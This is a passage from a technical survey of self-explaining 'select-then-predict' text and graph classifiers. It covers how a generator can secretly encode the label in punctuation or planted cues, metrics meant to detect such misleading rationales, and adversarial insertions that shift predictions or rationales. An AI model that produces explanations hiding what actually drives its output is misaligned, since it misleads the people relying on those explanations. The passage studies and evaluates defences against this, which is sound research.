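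A metric could also score well by rejecting every rationale. To check for this, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to show all the relevant nodes in their rationales. EST rejected only 1% of these rationales on the coloured nodes and 1% to 7% on the digits. Suf rejected 76% to 93% on the coloured nodes and 35% to 86% on the digits, so its 99% rejection rate for planted rationales on the digits is weak evidence that it can detect them. Azzolin and colleagues did not run this check on the reviews.

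*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that the permitted changes affect which model looks best. On one artificial dataset, the model LECI scored higher than GSAT for sufficiency (81 to 78) when the changes included swapped complements, but lower (82 to 84) when the only change was deleting edges.

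They also showed that common necessity metrics don't penalize padding. Suppose a rationale has one relevant word, and the metric deletes each selected word with 10% probability. The chance of deleting the relevant word is 10% whether the rationale has three words or thirty. If the metric instead deletes exactly one selected word, the chance falls from one in three to one in thirty, so the padded rationale gets a worse score. When they enlarged GSAT's rationales from 30% to 90% of the graph, the score on a fixed-probability metric rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the score on their fixed-number version fell from 54 to 34.

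EST does not penalise padding either, and like STRIPE-X it can miss a hidden cue in a rationale that also contains all the evidence.

### A convincing false rationale

Azzolin and colleagues also planted rationales that, unlike punctuation, look right to a person. They added coloured patches to two corners of each digit image, with a different colour for each digit, and trained SMGNN and GSAT to show only the digit and its immediate surroundings as the rationale.

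SMGNN and GSAT were almost perfectly accurate, and their rationales matched the intended one with an F1 of 99%. But when the researchers swapped the colours for those of other digits, accuracy fell to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. Blacking out the digit reduced accuracy to about 9%, roughly the level of guessing. The models therefore needed both the digit and the colours, but their rationales showed only the digit.

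EST rejected 51% of SMGNN's rationales and 54% of GSAT's, while RFid− rejected 0% and 16%. Someone comparing the rationales with human annotations would have found almost nothing wrong with them.

### False rationales without planting

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the models with their normal losses, choosing settings that favour short rationales. The table leaves out the molecules and a DIR model that failed to learn the digits. The last column describes example runs.

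| Data | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the model selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet for negative, nothing for positive |
| Coloured nodes | DIR (1% of nodes) | 98.0% | 70.2% | Violet for negative, about one blue node for positive |
| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | About one red node for negative, one blue for positive |
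| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
| Reviews | DIR (10% of nodes) | 82.5% | 49.5% | Comma and full stop for negative, often stop words for positive |
| Reviews | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| Reviews | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |

DIR's result on the reviews is the closest to a text classifier with a punctuation code. Every sentence contains both marks, so their presence doesn't indicate the sentiment, yet DIR consistently selected them for negative sentences and stayed accurate. In the displayed examples, EST rejected two of the three punctuation rationales, while Fid− and RFid− rejected none.

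The researchers cut DIR's share of selected nodes from 60% to 10% for this experiment. Its accuracy was still within two points of the ordinary version's, so a developer who wanted shorter rationales might well have accepted the change. With their usual settings, SMGNN and GSAT did not produce punctuation codes on the reviews. GSAT's perfect score on the reviews is uninformative, because a rationale that contains the whole sentence leaves nothing to delete.

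GSAT's rationales on the coloured nodes may not be codes. A single blue node looks relevant but cannot show that blue is in the majority. However, GSAT gives unselected nodes a lower weight instead of removing them, so its predictor may still be able to count them. In that case, the predictor could find the majority without a code from the generator, and the user would not see the evidence because the display threshold hides those nodes.

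### From graphs to ordinary text

The theorem's argument also applies fairly directly to RNP. Nearly every review contains a comma and a full stop, which can serve as an anchor set. The original RNP penalises every selected word, so a one-word code that always gives the right label has the smallest possible length penalty. If the generator must instead select a target share of words, it has to pad the code, but the DIR result suggests that a fixed share does not prevent the problem.

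EST is also easy to apply to text. A developer would keep the selected words, delete about half of the others at random, and rerun the generator and predictor, perhaps 50 times per review. This needs no human-marked words or extra trained models, whereas STRIPE-X needs two extra trained models and few distinct selections. EST tests whether unselected words can change the model's prediction, while STRIPE-X tests whether the selection reveals the true label.

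The rejection rates may not carry over to ordinary text models. In the review graphs, a language model computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so deleting the node for "terrible" may leave traces of it in the vectors of neighbouring words. Azzolin and colleagues gave the comma and full stop fixed vectors to keep out such traces. An ordinary text model would process the shortened text from scratch, so deletions would remove more of the evidence and EST might catch more codes.

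It might also reject more good rationales, because half a review is unlike the training texts. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider a false alarm less harmful than missing a misleading rationale. SMGNN's 4.3% on the reviews suggests that false alarms can be rare, but this result comes from only one model, tested on short sentences.

### Irrelevant sentences in the input

Adding text, by contrast, tests whether the generator can leave out something irrelevant. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) inserted a sentence into each test input without changing the correct label. For example, "The tea looks horrible" might be added to a favourable review of a beer's appearance. A select-then-predict model should be able to ignore this sentence by not selecting it.

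Two rationale models built on BERT, VIB and SPECTRA, were compared with an ordinary BERT classifier that reads the whole input. VIB limits how much the rationale can reveal about the input, and SPECTRA chooses words by solving an optimisation problem instead of sampling. Inserting random words or unrelated Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only one or two points. The table shows the effect of inserting sentences written to mislead, averaged over insertion at the start and at the end. Scores are accuracies, except for SQuAD, where they are F1 scores for the answers.

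| Dataset | Ordinary BERT, before / after | VIB, before / after | SPECTRA, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 90.7 / 77.9 | 87.8 / 82.6 | 84.0 / 76.5 |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 70.7 / 63.0 | 65.4 / 63.6 | 63.8 / 63.3 |
| SQuAD (finding an answer) | 87.2 / 59.1 | 77.1 / 56.5 | 65.5 / 45.5 |
| Beer: appearance | 93.8 / 59.5 | 93.8 / 88.0 | 95.4 / 89.7 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 99.5 / 79.3 | 94.0 / 59.3 | 94.5 / 51.3 |

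The rationale models' scores fell less than ordinary BERT's on every task except hotel cleanliness, where SPECTRA's fell to chance. On SQuAD and MultiRC, part of this advantage comes from their lower starting scores. The hotel failure depended on the wording of the added sentence. When it said that "my car" was dirty or clean, VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with half the time for "old" or "new". VIB had apparently learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described.

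Chen and colleagues also measured the attack capture rate, the share of the added text that the model selects. On the hotel reviews, it was 18% for VIB and 32% for SPECTRA. Accuracy fell by 35 points for VIB and 43 for SPECTRA, but rationale F1 fell by about one point for each. Selecting one adjective can reverse the prediction while barely changing the overlap with human marks.

Training on human-marked rationales raised VIB's rationale F1 on MultiRC from 16% to 36%, but it also raised the capture rate from 36% to 59%. On FEVER, MultiRC and SQuAD, the added sentences lowered the supervised version's score more than the unsupervised version's. VIB's score on SQuAD fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence was added at the start, but only to 72.1 when it was added at the end.

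A more successful remedy was to insert two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalise the generator for selecting them. This raised VIB's accuracy on the altered FEVER texts from 82.6% to 87.0%, although the test sentences were quite different from the Wikipedia ones.

A low capture rate does not rule out a code. A generator might read the added sentence "The tea looks horrible", wrongly decide that the review is negative, and select a comma to signal this. The capture rate would be zero, the best possible score, even though the added sentence changed the prediction. Developers can look for possible codes by finding reviews in which the prediction changes although the generator selected none of the added words. In those cases, the added text must have affected the prediction through the generator's choice of other words. That choice may be a code, or the generator may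 have switched from good evidence to poor evidence.

### Stable predictions, shifting rationales

In a later study, *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) examined the opposite case, in which the prediction stays the same and the rationale changes. They tested RNP, FR, VIB, SPECTRA and DR, which trains its generator and predictor at different speeds. They added meaningless text to the input, whereas the attacker of Liu and colleagues selects misleading words already in the review.

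The rationales of all five models moved from relevant words to punctuation, other meaningless tokens or the added text, while the predictions mostly stayed the same. Among the affected beer reviews, 57% of RNP's rationales shifted towards meaningless tokens. The figure for FR on the hotel reviews was 67%. In 48% of the affected beer reviews, DR selected remarks that were not about appearance.

Neither BERT encoders nor training on human-marked rationales prevented this. Training RNP on misleading examples to protect its predictions did not reliably protect its rationales.

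Zhang and colleagues describe many of these shifts as degeneration, but a predictor can be correct when given only a full stop even if the full stop is not a code for the label. The usual annotated beer reviews are nearly all positive, so a predictor that outputs "positive" by default would seldom be wrong on them. The balanced hotel reviews are therefore better evidence. The added text was also chosen to disrupt these particular models, so the percentages do not measure how often rationales shift in normal use.

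### Different lengths and different seeds

Rationales can also change without any added text. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran self-explaining graph models a second time with their own rationales as input. If a rationale contains what the model needs, the model should select the same parts again. All four types of model they examined gave some edges different scores the second time.

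On an artificial dataset with known correct rationales, most of the changes affected unimportant edges. Tai and colleagues suggest that the generator identifies important edges by their own features but scores many others by their surroundings, which change when most of the graph is removed. To address this, they lower the score of any edge that changes between the two runs.

With a weak length penalty, SMGNN was about 95% to 97% accurate and its scores for important edges were largely stable. As the penalty grew, those scores depended more on the edges' surroundings, and accuracy fell to 93% and then, at the strongest setting, to 81%. Shortening rationales may therefore make them less stable before accuracy drops enough to reveal the problem.

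Rerunning the model on its own rationale is a weak test for codes in text. If the rationale is one comma, the generator can only select the comma again or select nothing. EST is a more demanding test because it restores some of the other words.

Retraining with different random seeds could provide more evidence. A comma can stand for "negative" in one run and "positive" in the next, whereas "stale" should count against a beer's aroma every time. A punctuation mark that switches labels between seeds is strong evidence of a code. A mark with a consistent label could still be a code, because a chance link in the training data might lead every run to use it the same way.

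The measurements also vary with the random seed. For SMGNN on the coloured nodes, Fid− rejected an average of 54% of the naturally trained rationales, with a spread of 45 points between seeds, while EST rejected an average of 87%, with a spread of 20 points. Azzolin and colleagues also left out one SMGNN run whose scores had all collapsed to zero on the reviews, and one DIR run with much lower accuracy.

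### Shortcuts that are already in the data

A model can also rely on a spurious correlation that the generator did not create. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, present an automated way to find such shortcuts in ordinary text classifiers and check whether a model uses them. The main steps are as follows:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
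2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
3. The researchers check whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning, and a different language model checks the edit.
5. The pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

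They tested this on MNLI, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The procedure selected ten patterns, including negation and word overlap between the sentences. For all three seeds, BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa, a related model, used six. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither model used this pattern. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not show that a classifier uses it.

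On two sets of film reviews, the method found that BERT used none of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since sentiment words are legitimate evidence. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so an edit might replace "terrible" with "awful". An unchanged prediction then shows only that the model does not depend on that particular word, and it may still depend on other words like it. This experiment also used only one seed.

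In a check of 100 accepted edits, six did not preserve the correct label. An edit can also change more than the intended pattern, and the method usually removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of each. The method cannot remove patterns that a short program cannot express, such as topic or style.

UNMASK would probably miss a punctuation code. Commas occur in nearly every review and do not predict the label, so the statistical test would discard them before editing began. A developer could adapt the method by running the same programs on both the rationales and the full reviews. If "contains a comma" predicts the label in the rationales but not in the full reviews, the generator's selection created the link. If "contains the word watery" predicts a bad aroma rating in both, the link was already in the data.

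## How architectures compare

Most successors to RNP keep the generator and predictor. Some add a component that reads the text the generator leaves out, while others change how the generator and predictor share parameters or replace the training objective. Each design addresses some causes of failure but not others.

### Penalising evidence in the complement

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third component to RNP, so later papers call the model 3PLAYER. Training works as follows:

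1. The generator splits each review into a rationale and a complement.
2. The main predictor learns to predict the label from the rationale, and a second predictor learns to predict it from the complement.
3. The generator learns to lower the main predictor's loss. It also incurs a penalty unless the complement predictor's loss is higher by a margin h.

The penalty is max(0, L_main − L_comp + h). Suppose h is 0.5 and the generator signals a negative review with a comma. The main loss is almost zero, but "stale cereal grains" is still in the complement, so the complement predictor's loss might be only 0.1. The penalty is then about 0.4, and the generator can reduce it by moving the phrase into the rationale.

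This penalizes a rationale that is only a code, but the generator can still add a comma as a code to a rationale that contains the evidence. The penalty also does little to prevent interlocking, because the main predictor still learns only from selected words. When Yu and colleagues had each model select one sentence per beer review, 3PLAYER's rationale F1 on palate was 50.3%, compared with 51.0% for RNP. On ERASER's film reviews, where people had marked many short phrases, 3PLAYER scored 28.0% and RNP scored 24.1%.

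### A generator for each label

CAR, the model of Chang and colleagues, selects a separate rationale for each possible label. For the label "negative", training uses three components:

1. A factual generator selects words from negative reviews.
2. A counterfactual generator selects words from positive reviews, with the aim of making them look negative.
3. A discriminator receives a rationale and estimates the probability that it came from a negative review.

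Training rewards the discriminator for classifying selections correctly, and both generators for selections that the discriminator classifies as factual. Another discriminator and two more generators are trained the same way for "positive".

Suppose the two labels are equally common, 98% of reviews with each label contain a comma, and "stale" occurs in 30% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones. If the factual generator always selects a comma, the counterfactual generator can copy it, and the discriminator's accuracy stays at 50%. If the factual generator selects "stale" whenever it occurs, the counterfactual generator can copy it in only 5% of positive reviews. The probability that a rationale with "stale" comes from a negative review is then 30/35, or 86%. The factual generator therefore does better by selecting words that are more common in negative reviews.

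Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which words occur independently of one another and the generators select each word independently. The proof therefore does not cover phrases such as "not great" or codes based on position. The same reasoning should still apply to positional codes, since every review has a first word that the counterfactual generator could select.

CAR does not remove spurious correlations. If "watery" is more common in reviews with bad aroma ratings, CAR treats it as evidence of a bad aroma. In one favourable review of a beer's appearance, CAR's rationale for the opposite label was "really light body like water", which describes how the beer feels in the mouth. When people read CAR's counterfactual rationales for hotel cleanliness, they guessed the wrong sentiment 69% of the time, but the selected words often came from remarks about other aspects.

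With about 10% of the words selected, CAR had a higher F1 than RNP on appearance and palate but a much lower one on aroma (40.1% against 57.3%). Chang and colleagues suggest that the marked aroma passages often mix praise with criticism, while CAR selects only one side. CAR finds support for whichever label it receives instead of classifying reviews, so it has no accuracy to compare with RNP's.

### Comparing the rationale with the full text

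Another group of models uses a predictor that reads the full text to guide the one that reads the rationale. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2021 model DMR is trained to bring the two predictors' label probabilities closer together and to make the internal features of the rationale statistically similar to those of the full text.

Matching the probabilities does not rule out a code. If the full-text predictor assigns 95% probability to a review being negative, a predictor that has learned the comma code can output 95% too. DMR's generator also receives the label as an input, which made codes easier to learn in the introspective model. DMR therefore has to rely mainly on feature matching to prevent them.

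A2R, the model of Yu and colleagues, is aimed at interlocking. It works in four steps:

1. The generator gives every token an attention weight.
2. One predictor reads all the tokens, with their internal representations multiplied by these weights.
3. Another predictor reads only the tokens with the highest weights, which form the rationale.
4. Each predictor learns to predict the label, and a further term in the loss penalises differences between their outputs.

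After training, only the predictor that reads the rationale is used, so excluded text is still guaranteed not to reach the predictor. During training, the generator learns through the soft-attention predictor, which still receives sentences with low weights, so interlocking is less likely.

The generator receives no gradient through the hard selection, so training cannot directly reward it for encoding the label in its choice of words. However, as with any soft attention, the predictor may not have relied on the highest-weighted words. The disagreement penalty reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Yu and colleagues found that results were reasonably stable with a penalty weight between 0.1 and 2.

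Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced DAR, the third model in this group, in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*. They first gave RNP's predictor full hotel reviews instead of rationales. On cleanliness, it labelled every review negative. On service, it recognised only 1% of the positive reviews, although it classified the rationales well. This suggests that the predictor had learned something other than the ordinary meaning of the words. However, it had trained on inputs with about 90% of the words set to zero, so full reviews would have been unfamiliar even to a predictor that used real evidence.

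DAR adds a fixed judge to the training:

1. Train a classifier on full reviews, then freeze its parameters.
2. Train a generator and a new predictor in the same way as RNP.
3. Give each rationale to the frozen classifier as well, and add its loss to the generator's objective.

The generator now minimises H(Y, pred(Z)) + H(Y, frozen(Z)) + Ω(M). If the rationale is only a comma, the new predictor may still have a loss close to zero, but the frozen classifier's loss is about 0.69 if it predicts at chance. The rationale "Stale cereal grains dominate" should give both models a low loss. Because the frozen classifier never changes, it cannot learn to match labels to the arbitrary tokens the generator selects to signal them.

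The generator can instead learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Hsia and colleagues showed that one well-chosen word can make a fixed evaluator output almost any label, and DAR's training rewards the generator for finding such words. A code made of sentiment words would also pass. For example, the generator could signal a bad film by selecting "terrible" from a remark about the writer's day.

Liu and colleagues offer a proof that, if every loss reaches its minimum, DAR's predictor gives the same output for the rationale and the full review. This does not follow from their equations, which show only that the frozen classifier gives the same output for both and that the new predictor matches it on the rationale. The new predictor never receives a full review in training, so the losses do not determine its output for one. In their experiments it classified full reviews well in most cases, so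 the conclusion may often hold in practice.

### One encoder for both components

In FR, the generator and predictor share an encoder, the network that turns words into vectors. The encoder first reads the full review, and a small linear layer uses each token's vector to compute the probability of selecting that token. The same encoder then reads the rationale, and a different linear layer predicts the label. FR has roughly half as many parameters as RNP because it shares the encoder.

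Sharing an encoder mainly addresses the difference in learning speed between the generator and the predictor. The predictor can no longer fit an early, poor selection independently, because any change to the shared encoder also affects the generator. The encoder also still processes full reviews, so it does not specialise completely in the selected words. DR keeps the generator and predictor separate and gives them different learning rates, in line with the finding that RNP does best when its predictor learns more slowly than its generator. However, a slower predictor can still learn a code if the generator keeps producing one.

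Liu and colleagues tested how much sharing is necessary by giving the models three-layer encoders.

| Shared layers | Beer aroma F1 | Hotel cleanliness F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (RNP) | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| First | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| First and second | 74.2% | 21.8% |
| Third | 64.1% | 34.0% |
| Second and third | 71.7% | 34.5% |
| All (FR) | 74.9% | 38.3% |

Full sharing was best on both datasets. On cleanliness, sharing only the last layer produced most of the gain, while on aroma it made almost no difference. The benefit on aroma shrank as the encoders gained layers, because RNP improved while FR stayed at about 75%. FR led RNP by 15 points with one layer, 11 with three, 6 with four and 4 with five.

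### Does FR rule out uninformative rationales?

Liu and colleagues also present a theorem that FR's predictor gives the same output for every uninformative rationale. If this were true, FR could not use a punctuation code in which a comma and a full stop stand for different labels.

They call a token t uninformative if

P(Y | X_s) = P(Y | X_s, t) for every subset X_s of the text,

so that adding t never changes what the other words imply about the label. The theorem assumes that training has reached the optimum, where the model's output equals P(Y | X). The argument has four steps:

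1. Adding an uninformative token to a review does not change the prediction.
2. The generator therefore selects the same original tokens as before.
3. The encoder therefore gives those tokens the same vectors as before.
4. This is possible only if an uninformative token leaves the encoder's internal state unchanged. All rationales made of such tokens then look the same to the predictor.

The second step fails because different rationales can lead to the same prediction. For example, "stale" and "stale cereal grains" could both give a 95% probability of a negative label. The third step fails because the linear layer reduces a vector of hundreds of numbers to one selection probability, and many different vectors give the same probability. The fourth step has a similar gap because it assumes that the recurrent network never maps two different states to the same result.

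The comma-and-full-stop code is a counterexample. Nearly every review contains both marks, so both are uninformative under the definition. If the review determines the label and the code conveys it perfectly, the model is at the optimum, as the theorem requires. Yet the predictor gives the two marks opposite labels. A shared encoder could support this code by using part of each token's vector to record the review's sentiment for the generator, and another part to record which punctuation mark the token is for the predictor.

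Liu and colleagues checked part of the argument by comparing the vectors for "good", a comma and a full stop in two short artificial phrases. The punctuation was closer to "good" in the generator's encoder than in RNP's separate predictor encoder. This suggests that a generator's encoder tends to give punctuation little meaning of its own, and FR's predictor would do the same because it shares that encoder. This is a plausible reason for FR's better rationales, but a much weaker claim than the theorem. FR also collapsed on HateXplain after training with a planted code, so sharing an encoder does not prevent the failure.

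The paper also says that FR does not degenerate as long as its accuracy is high, and that developers can therefore tune it without human-marked words. This advice has no basis without the theorem, because a successful code also produces high accuracy.

### Several generators, noise and outside guidance

MGR trains several generators with one predictor. If one generator selects the wrong sentence early in training, the predictor still receives other sentences from the other generators, which makes interlocking less likely. Codes are also harder to establish, because two generators that use a comma to signal opposite labels would cancel each other out. The generators could still converge on the same code, since training pushes all of them toward whichever code the shared predictor has learned.

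Adding random words from the review to each rationale during training, before it reaches the predictor, could have a similar effect. A lone comma would no longer be a reliable signal. But the generator could repeat the signal, and the random words would also interfere with short pieces of real evidence.

G-RAT uses a separate soft-attention model to guide the generator's selection. The guide takes the whole review as input, so it can steer the generator away from a poor starting point. It helps only as far as its attention weights identify the evidence, a limitation it shares with A2R.

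### Changing what the generator maximises

The designs described so far mostly keep RNP's goal of finding the selection most informative about the label. MCD, the method from *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, instead requires that the rest of the text add no information about the label once the rationale is known. This condition targets spurious correlations. For example, the word "watery" fails it if the smell passage would still change the prediction of the aroma rating. But the condition amounts to P(Y | Z) = P(Y | X), which a perfect code also satisfies if the predictor used to estimate P(Y | Z) has learned the code.

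*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) looks at what remains after removing the rationale. Its generator maximises the difference between the label probabilities given the full text and given the complement:

D_KL( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | complement) ).

If the full review gives a 95% probability of a negative label and the complement gives 50%, the divergence is about 0.49. Deleting a comma leaves the probability at 95%, so the divergence is zero. Deleting "watery" also gives a divergence near zero if the smell passage remains. The generator therefore gains nothing by selecting punctuation or spurious words.

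This removes the reward for the simplest codes, but like other tests on the complement, it misses the code in the three-bit example and works poorly on repetitive reviews.

The 2025 successor, *Breaking Free from MMI*, rewards selections that produce internal vectors with a large norm, or length, on the premise that a trained network responds strongly to input it can use and weakly to input that resembles noise. To the extent that this measure replaces accuracy as the reward, the generator gains nothing directly by conveying the label through a comma. However, a network can also respond strongly to a spurious word, so a large norm shows that the network can use the word, but not that the word is a reason for the label.

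### Why pretrained encoders can make things worse

A better encoder might be expected to find better rationales. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* compares small recurrent networks (GRUs) with BERT on short aroma reviews and finds the opposite:

| Encoder | RNP F1 | FR F1 | G-RAT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, one layer | 41.8% | 50.2% | 52.9% |
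| GRU, three layers | 44.9% | 53.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT | 32.0% | 39.5% | 38.4% |

Adding recurrent layers helped every model, while switching to BERT lowered F1 by about 10 to 15 points compared with one recurrent layer. The BERT figures come from an earlier paper, so the training procedures may also have differed.

The paper attributes the problem to similarity between token vectors. In each of BERT's 12 layers, every token's vector absorbs information from the other tokens. The researchers found that the vectors within a text differed much less after the last layer than after earlier ones. RoBERTa and ELECTRA, a similar model, showed the same pattern. If the vectors for "stale" and a comma are nearly the same, the generator has difficulty distinguishing them. Each vector may also reflect the sentiment of the whole review, which would give the generator the label information that a code requires.

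The researchers also counted failures directly. They counted a rationale as a failure if the prediction was correct, the overlap with the human marks was at most 20%, and at least 30% of the rationale's tokens were punctuation or function words such as articles and pronouns. RNP with BERT failed on 48% of the aroma reviews, significantly more often than with a GRU. The 30% threshold is easy to meet, since ordinary sentences often contain that many such tokens. Raising it to 50% reduced the failure rate to 12%.

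Another of their experiments is less convincing. A BERT classifier trained on appearance predicted the aroma and palate labels better than a GRU classifier did, which they interpret as greater reliance on spurious correlations. But in their example, a review rates appearance favourably and aroma and palate unfavourably, and BERT predicted all three correctly. A model that relied on the correlation between aspects would have predicted the same label for all three. BERT may instead have learned a more general understanding of praise and criticism.

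PLMR, the paper's proposed model, divides a single BERT between the two components:

1. The first seven layers form the generator. The last two of these remove tokens in stages, so that unselected words stop influencing the others.
2. The tokens that survive both stages form the rationale.
3. The remaining five layers form the predictor.
4. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, and an extra term rewards rationales that predict the label better than the full text does.

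On short reviews with 10% of the words selected, the new way of selecting words and the extra term together raised F1 from RNP's 25.2% to 56.8% on appearance, from 32.0% to 64.0% on aroma, and from 29.7% to 50.2% on palate. Most of the gain came from the new way of selecting words, since F1 without the extra term was 55.0%, 59.5% and 47.1%.

PLMR may not fully exclude the text it drops. The paper's formula gives the predictor the selected words, but BERT's later layers normally receive the output of its earlier layers. If PLMR's predictor works this way, the vector for each selected token already contains information from the rest of the review. The predictor could then recover the label from a comma's vector even if the choice of tokens did not encode the label, and dropping a sentence would not guarantee that it had no influence on the prediction.

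DAR also improved rationales with BERT. On appearance, RNP classified 92.1% of reviews correctly, but its rationale F1 was 20.5%, only slightly above the roughly 17% expected from a random selection of the same length. DAR raised F1 to 72.8%, with an accuracy of 89.9%. Its F1 was still below the 79.8% it reached with a GRU, and Liu and colleagues say they do not know why pretrained models are so difficult to use in this design.

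Pretrained encoders sometimes do better than recurrent ones. On ERASER's film reviews, RNP with BERT had an F1 of 32.2%, compared with 24.1% for the recurrent version that Yu and colleagues trained. The evidence for severe degeneration comes mostly from beer reviews, where the generator can select text about any of several aspects.

### Learning rationales from a larger model

Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Their method, REKD, first trains a large select-then-predict model as the teacher. The student then learns from two sources:

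1. Its own objective, which rewards correct predictions and a rationale of the target length.
2. The teacher's outputs, which consist of a selection probability for every token and a probability for every label.

A temperature setting makes these probabilities less extreme at the start of training and gradually sharpens them. The student can therefore learn roughly which words matter before it learns definite selections. Distillation gives the student's generator direct feedback on each token, so the generator depends less on an untrained predictor, which should reduce interlocking.

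The table shows the average accuracy on IMDB film reviews over ten random seeds. The rationale models selected about 10% of the tokens.

| Model | Full text | Rationale, ordinary training | Rationale, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (teacher) | 91.4% | 91.2% | – |
| BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

When trained with a teacher, both students were more accurate than classifiers of the same size that read the full text. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's rationales contain strong patterns that the small classifiers had not learned. But the full-text classifiers had no teacher, so the students' advantage may come partly from learning the teacher's label probabilities. On small photographs, where the models selected about 15% of the image, distillation raised the accuracy of a small vision model from 88.9% to 96.8%.

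Dai and Goebel do not report rationale F1, because they do not consider agreement with people an objective measure. In their example, a model bases a cancer diagnosis on the name of a hospital. The name would be a faithful rationale, and a useful one, because it would warn a doctor not to trust the prediction. They prefer to measure accuracy with a limit on the rationale's length.

Their example is a good argument against treating every disagreement with people as a failure. But a code also maximises accuracy under a length limit, as L2X's single-pixel selections showed. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that models like theirs can still learn covert signals, but argue that imitating a validated teacher limits the student's freedom to invent its own. This protection depends on how good the validation is, because a student can also learn the teacher's code, and step-by-step feedback on the selection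 would make that easier.

### The same model with different scores

The table lists rationale F1 scores on beer reviews from ordinary training. Scores are comparable only within a group, and even then with some caution. *Boosting Explainability* took most of its comparison figures from earlier papers.

| Source and setting | Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: one sentence per review | RNP | 72.8% | 65.9% | 51.0% |
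| | 3PLAYER | 68.2% | 66.7% | 50.3% |
| | A2R | 72.9% | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| *FR*, Liu and colleagues: tokens, about the human share | RNP | 72.3% | 58.1% | 65.5% |
| | DMR | 70.7% | 59.3% | 52.0% |
| | A2R | 72.5% | 63.2% | 57.4% |
| | FR | 82.8% | 73.4% | 67.0% |
| DAR, Liu and colleagues: tokens, about the human share | DAR | 79.8% | 74.4% | 66.6% |
| Chang and colleagues: tokens, 10–12% | RNP | 56.2% | 57.3% | 47.5% |
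| | CAR | 59.9% | 40.1% | 50.9% |
| *Boosting Explainability*: correlated reviews, about 20% | RNP | 42.0% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| | FR | 79.6% | 65.2% | 45.3% |
| | G-RAT | 82.6% | 68.2% | 47.6% |
| | MCD | 82.3% | 72.8% | 50.5% |
| | PLMR (BERT) | 89.0% | 81.9% | 55.8% |

RNP's score on palate ranges from 27.8% to 65.5%. The scores of 51.0% and 65.5% come from experiments that differ in selection unit, training method and probably F1 calculation. Selecting tokens is not always easier, since RNP's score on aroma is almost eight points lower in the *FR* paper. A2R also lost about seven points on aroma when Liu and colleagues changed it to select tokens, but less than one point on palate.

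The choice of reviews has a large effect on scores. Lei and colleagues picked reviews in which the aspect ratings were less correlated, while *Boosting Explainability* uses the original, correlated data. With about 10% of the words selected, FR scored 63.2%, 68.2% and 61.8% on the less correlated reviews, and 52.6%, 52.1% and 42.3% on the correlated ones. The largest drop, on palate, was almost 20 points.

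Rationale length affects F1 even when the selection is nearly perfect. People marked about 18% of the tokens for appearance. A model that selects only 10.4% cannot find more than about 57% of the marked tokens, so its F1 cannot exceed about 72%. PLMR scored 70.0% at that length, 89.0% when it selected 19.5%, and 72.9% when it selected 29.3%. Someone who compared the first two scores might conclude that one model was far better, although both used the same architecture.

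Researchers also tune and choose their models differently. Liu and colleagues chose the version of DAR with the best accuracy on the development set, but chose the version of each retrained baseline with the best F1 on the test set, which favours the baselines. They used one fixed random seed for all of these models, and noticed that the best settings for DMR varied a lot between seeds. Chang and colleagues report the best result from a set of training settings.

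These differences can change a paper's main claim. DAR's reported improvement of up to 8.6 points compares its 66.6% on palate with the 58.0% that Yu and colleagues reported for A2R with whole sentences. The comparison leaves out FR, which had scored 67.0% in a very similar setting. RNP, the original model, had scored 65.5% there, so DAR's lead over it might be only about one point. Of the three beer and three hotel aspects, DAR has the higher F1 on three and FR on the other three.

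On palate, A2R scores 7 points higher than RNP in the experiments of Yu and colleagues but 8 points lower in the *FR* paper. FR leads RNP more consistently, on all six aspects in the original paper and again on the correlated beer reviews, but the same research group produced most of these results. A reliable ranking would require training all the models on the same reviews, with the same selection unit, lengths and amount of tuning, and with several random seeds.

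## Free-text rationales that give away the label

Many text classifiers are now general language models that output a label and a sentence or two explaining it. Asked about the aroma of the stale beer, such a model might answer "negative" and add, "The reviewer clearly disliked the smell." That sentence gives away the label but doesn't mention the stale cereal grains or anything else that could have led to it. This problem, called label leakage, is the counterpart of degeneration in written explanations, except that the explanation reveals the label openly instead of in a code.

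### No text is excluded

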